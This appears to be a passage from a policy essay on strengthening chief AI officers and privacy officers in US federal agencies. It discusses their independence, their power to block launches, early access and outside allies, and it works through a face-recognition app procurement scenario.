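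Freedom from instructions is meant to stop managers from dictating what the officer finds. The best example of its value is Nuala O'Connor Kelly, Homeland Security's first chief privacy officer, who kept her superiors from editing her office's thorough assessments of US-VISIT.

But this independence only helps if the officer wants to use it to restrain the department. Kelly's successors had clearer legal independence than she did, yet in 2025 their office made the department's privacy analyses harder for the public to obtain.

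### The power to stop a use

A power to refuse systems shifts the burden of persuasion from the officer to the people who want them. The best evidence that such a power could work comes from the minimum-practices rule, which did not depend on an officer. Veterans Affairs and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) both withdrew systems in the months around the rule's April 2026 deadline, though neither explained why.

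Chief AI officers have the narrower power to decide on exceptions to the rules. Nobody has publicly credited one with using that power to end a named use of AI, and it may even have helped some uses continue, such as the licence-plate tool that ICE relabelled as a pilot.

The power to grant exceptions also leads colleagues to come to the CAIO for permission to skip a rule, and an officer who wants to be helpful will often find a reason to give it. The Homeland Security directive goes furthest by letting the CAIO waive even prohibitions. A power to refuse a launch would apply to every risky system, not just to those whose sponsors ask for special treatment.

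### Early access, staff and money

Early access helps because a plan is easier to change before anyone has signed a contract. Early access also helps with the kind of neglect Vermeule described in the Jotwell review. For example, a fraud team working to a deadline may never think about claimants who share an address. Someone at the meeting who mentions them can change the design even without formal power.

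US-VISIT, which had its own privacy officer, is the best example of early access. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, consulted its data protection officer about its fraud list too late.

At IP Australia, one senior executive both promoted and oversaw AI, but many tools had no risk assessment on record. Access was not enough there, because someone who knows about a system still has to spend time examining it or have staff who can.

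The best figures on resources come from the French survey, in which professional DPOs, most of whom had budgets, were more often involved in AI projects than occasional DPOs. Their budgets may not explain this difference, but money would help a DPO who is involved, for example by paying for an independent test of a vendor's product.

Money does little to strengthen oversight if the organisation spends it on something else. The Pentagon's digital and AI office had far more money than any other CAIO's office, but left most of its responsible AI positions unfilled. An agency that wants a larger budget to increase oversight would have to reserve some of it for that purpose.

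### An outside ally

An ally outside the organisation gives managers a reason to listen to an officer they would rather ignore. There is some evidence for this in Kalev and Dobbin (2006), *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, which noted that in early studies, government reviews of employers' affirmative action had increased both the number and the rank of Black employees, though evidence for the years after 1980 was sparse. The finding is about the reviews themselves, but they would probably also help an affirmative action officer, who could tell a reluctant manager that an inspector was going to ask for the figures.

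Similarly, Bamberger and Mulligan found that fear of the Federal Trade Commission strengthened corporate privacy officers, and Schlanger believes that internal offices need outside support.

But the ally has to be willing to act. The Brennan Center, a legal research group, pointed out that Congress had required Homeland Security to protect civil rights and privacy. Yet the department's civil rights office lost most of its staff. Isacson and colleagues want Congress to give the department new powers and money for oversight. That could help, but only if later members of Congress object when the department doesn't use them.

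OMB is a particularly weak ally for a cautious CAIO because it may support the popular project that the CAIO is appealing against.

### Independence or access

Features that protect an officer's independence can make it harder for the officer to take part in decisions. If the head of a fraud office knows that the privacy officer can report to Congress without permission, the head may stop inviting the officer to early meetings, where people say careless things. But an officer who is always included may come to share management's aims.

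In 1991 the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues described a similar dilemma for affirmative action officers. The officers worked for the employer, but their job was to make it follow a law that some managers disliked. The law was ambiguous, so officers had to interpret what it required. Managers might stop cooperating with an officer who interpreted it strictly, but a lenient officer might end up just making existing practices look lawful.

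Schlanger's case studies include searches of travellers' laptops at the border and the sharing of information about the Occupy protests. Security officials would be unlikely to discuss these matters freely with someone they saw as an opponent. But a civil rights officer who kept their trust by never objecting would be no use to travellers or protesters.

Organisations can reduce this trade-off by dividing the work. At Homeland Security, the privacy officers in the operating divisions had access to project teams, and Kelly had the standing to take up disputes they could not win. A legal duty to consult the officer also helps, though managers can comply with it and still hold the real discussion beforehand, without the officer.

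The right balance probably depends on why a project is risky. Most risky projects probably result from carelessness rather than malice, and for these it is better to have an officer who hears about them early and gets on well with the staff. To stop a system that the agency's leaders badly want and know to be harmful, the officer needs independence and an ally whom the leaders fear, because friendly advice is unlikely to be enough.

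### Checks inside the executive branch

Legal scholars have debated whether officials should restrain their own government. The US Constitution relies mainly on Congress and the courts to check the president. In *Internal Separation of Powers*, Katyal (2006) argued that Congress had largely given up this role and that the executive branch was making much of the law itself. As a second-best solution, he proposed checks within the executive branch: agencies with overlapping responsibilities, stronger protection for civil servants and a way to settle disputes inside the government. When agencies overlap, a president who ignores one agency's objection is likely to hear it again from another.

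By this standard, the CAIO is a poor internal check, because the agency head can replace them at will. A separate privacy or civil rights office provides some overlap, which is one reason the cuts at Homeland Security also matter for AI.

The law professor Gillian Metzger added that internal and external checks depend on each other. An inspector general's report has more effect if Congress holds a hearing on it, and the hearing is better if someone inside the agency has kept good records. If Metzger is right, internal checks cannot fully make up for a Congress that has stopped paying attention. *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency*, a reply to Katyal, attributed his proposal to frustration with Congress's feeble efforts to limit presidential war powers.

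The main objection is that voters elect a president, not a CAIO, to run the government. Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, defended presidential control of agencies in a 2001 article, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Nominee Elena Kagan* treats as the fullest statement of her views on executive power. In this view, presidential control makes agencies more effective and lets voters know whom to blame. If a president promises to use AI to find fraud and an unelected official blocks the software for four years, voters have a fair complaint.

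The objection is strong against a permanent veto but much weaker against the other features in the table. An officer who sees plans early and writes down objections leaves the decision with the agency head. Voters may even find it easier to assign blame if the agency head has to sign any decision to reject the officer's advice. Besides, under M-25-21 the person who accepts a system's risk is often a programme manager, who is unelected, like the officer.

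Congress is elected too, so if it passes a law that requires an agency to consult an officer, the officer is carrying out the wishes of elected politicians, though perhaps not those of the current president. The harder question is how far Congress can limit a president's power to remove such an officer. A duty to report a removal avoids most of that dispute because the president can still remove the officer.

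### A face-recognition purchase

Suppose a federal police agency wants a phone app that checks the faces of people its officers stop against a database of photographs. The app would almost certainly count as high-impact. The vendor advertises excellent accuracy, but its tests used well-lit passport photographs, and the officers often work at night. The CAIO has doubts, while the deputy director for operations wants the app by summer.

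The CAIO post could have three more features. First, the agency would have to show the CAIO its plan 30 days before asking vendors for bids. Second, the CAIO could stop the launch, and only the agency head could overrule that decision, personally and in writing. Third, to give the CAIO an outside ally, the written reasons for overruling would go to the inspector general and two congressional committees within 30 days.

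| Stage | CAIO under M-25-21 | CAIO with the three features |
|---|---|---|
| The agency plans the purchase | May hear about it at a board meeting, or only after the agency has signed | Sees the plan first, and asks for a contract that requires tests on photographs taken at night |
| The vendor refuses to share its test data | Can refuse a waiver from testing, but the agency may already have paid | The agency can still choose another vendor |
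| Operations asks for a street trial before finishing the safeguards | Can refuse to certify it | Can refuse to certify it |
| Tests show that one search in 200 names the wrong person | Can warn the deputy secretary, but the manager responsible may accept the risk and launch | Can block the launch until officers have to confirm a match in a second way before detaining anyone |
| The agency head wants to launch anyway | Need not answer the CAIO's objection | Must overrule the CAIO in writing |
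| The app is in use | Outsiders may first learn of it from the next inventory | The inspector general and the committees already have the reasons |

If officers make 100,000 searches a year, an error rate of one in 200 would produce 500 wrong names. Under M-25-21, the agency could test the app properly, record this number in the impact assessment and launch it. As with the fraud-scoring software, the CAIO could not stop the launch if the agency sought no exceptions.

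With the added features, the app would probably still launch, but with better tests in the contract and a rule that officers must check a match before acting on it. The deputy director would have good reason to agree to both changes in spring rather than ask the agency head to sign an embarrassing letter in June. Most of the effect would come from this earlier bargaining, so written refusals might be rare even if the system worked well.

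The purchase would take longer, and during the delay officers might fail to identify a missing child or a dangerous suspect. A timid CAIO might also block useful tools, because people will notice a wrongful arrest more readily than a crime that police would have solved with the app. The agency head can overrule the CAIO, which limits this danger if the head has time to consider the case.

The agency head could also get around the arrangement by giving the CAIO title to someone willing to approve the launch, since none of the three features protects the CAIO from dismissal. The head would then never have to write the letter. If the CAIO is also the CIO who chose the app, the CAIO may not object at all. The congressional committees might ignore the reasons they receive, especially if the president's party controls the committees.

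OMB could require early notice and the CAIO's approval in a new memorandum, though a later director could remove both requirements. A lasting duty to report to Congress would need a statute. The same statute could require the agency head to tell the committees whenever a CAIO leaves or loses the title, and to include any objections the CAIO had not withdrawn. Congress would then get the same information whether the agency head overruled the CAIO or replaced them to get the app approved.
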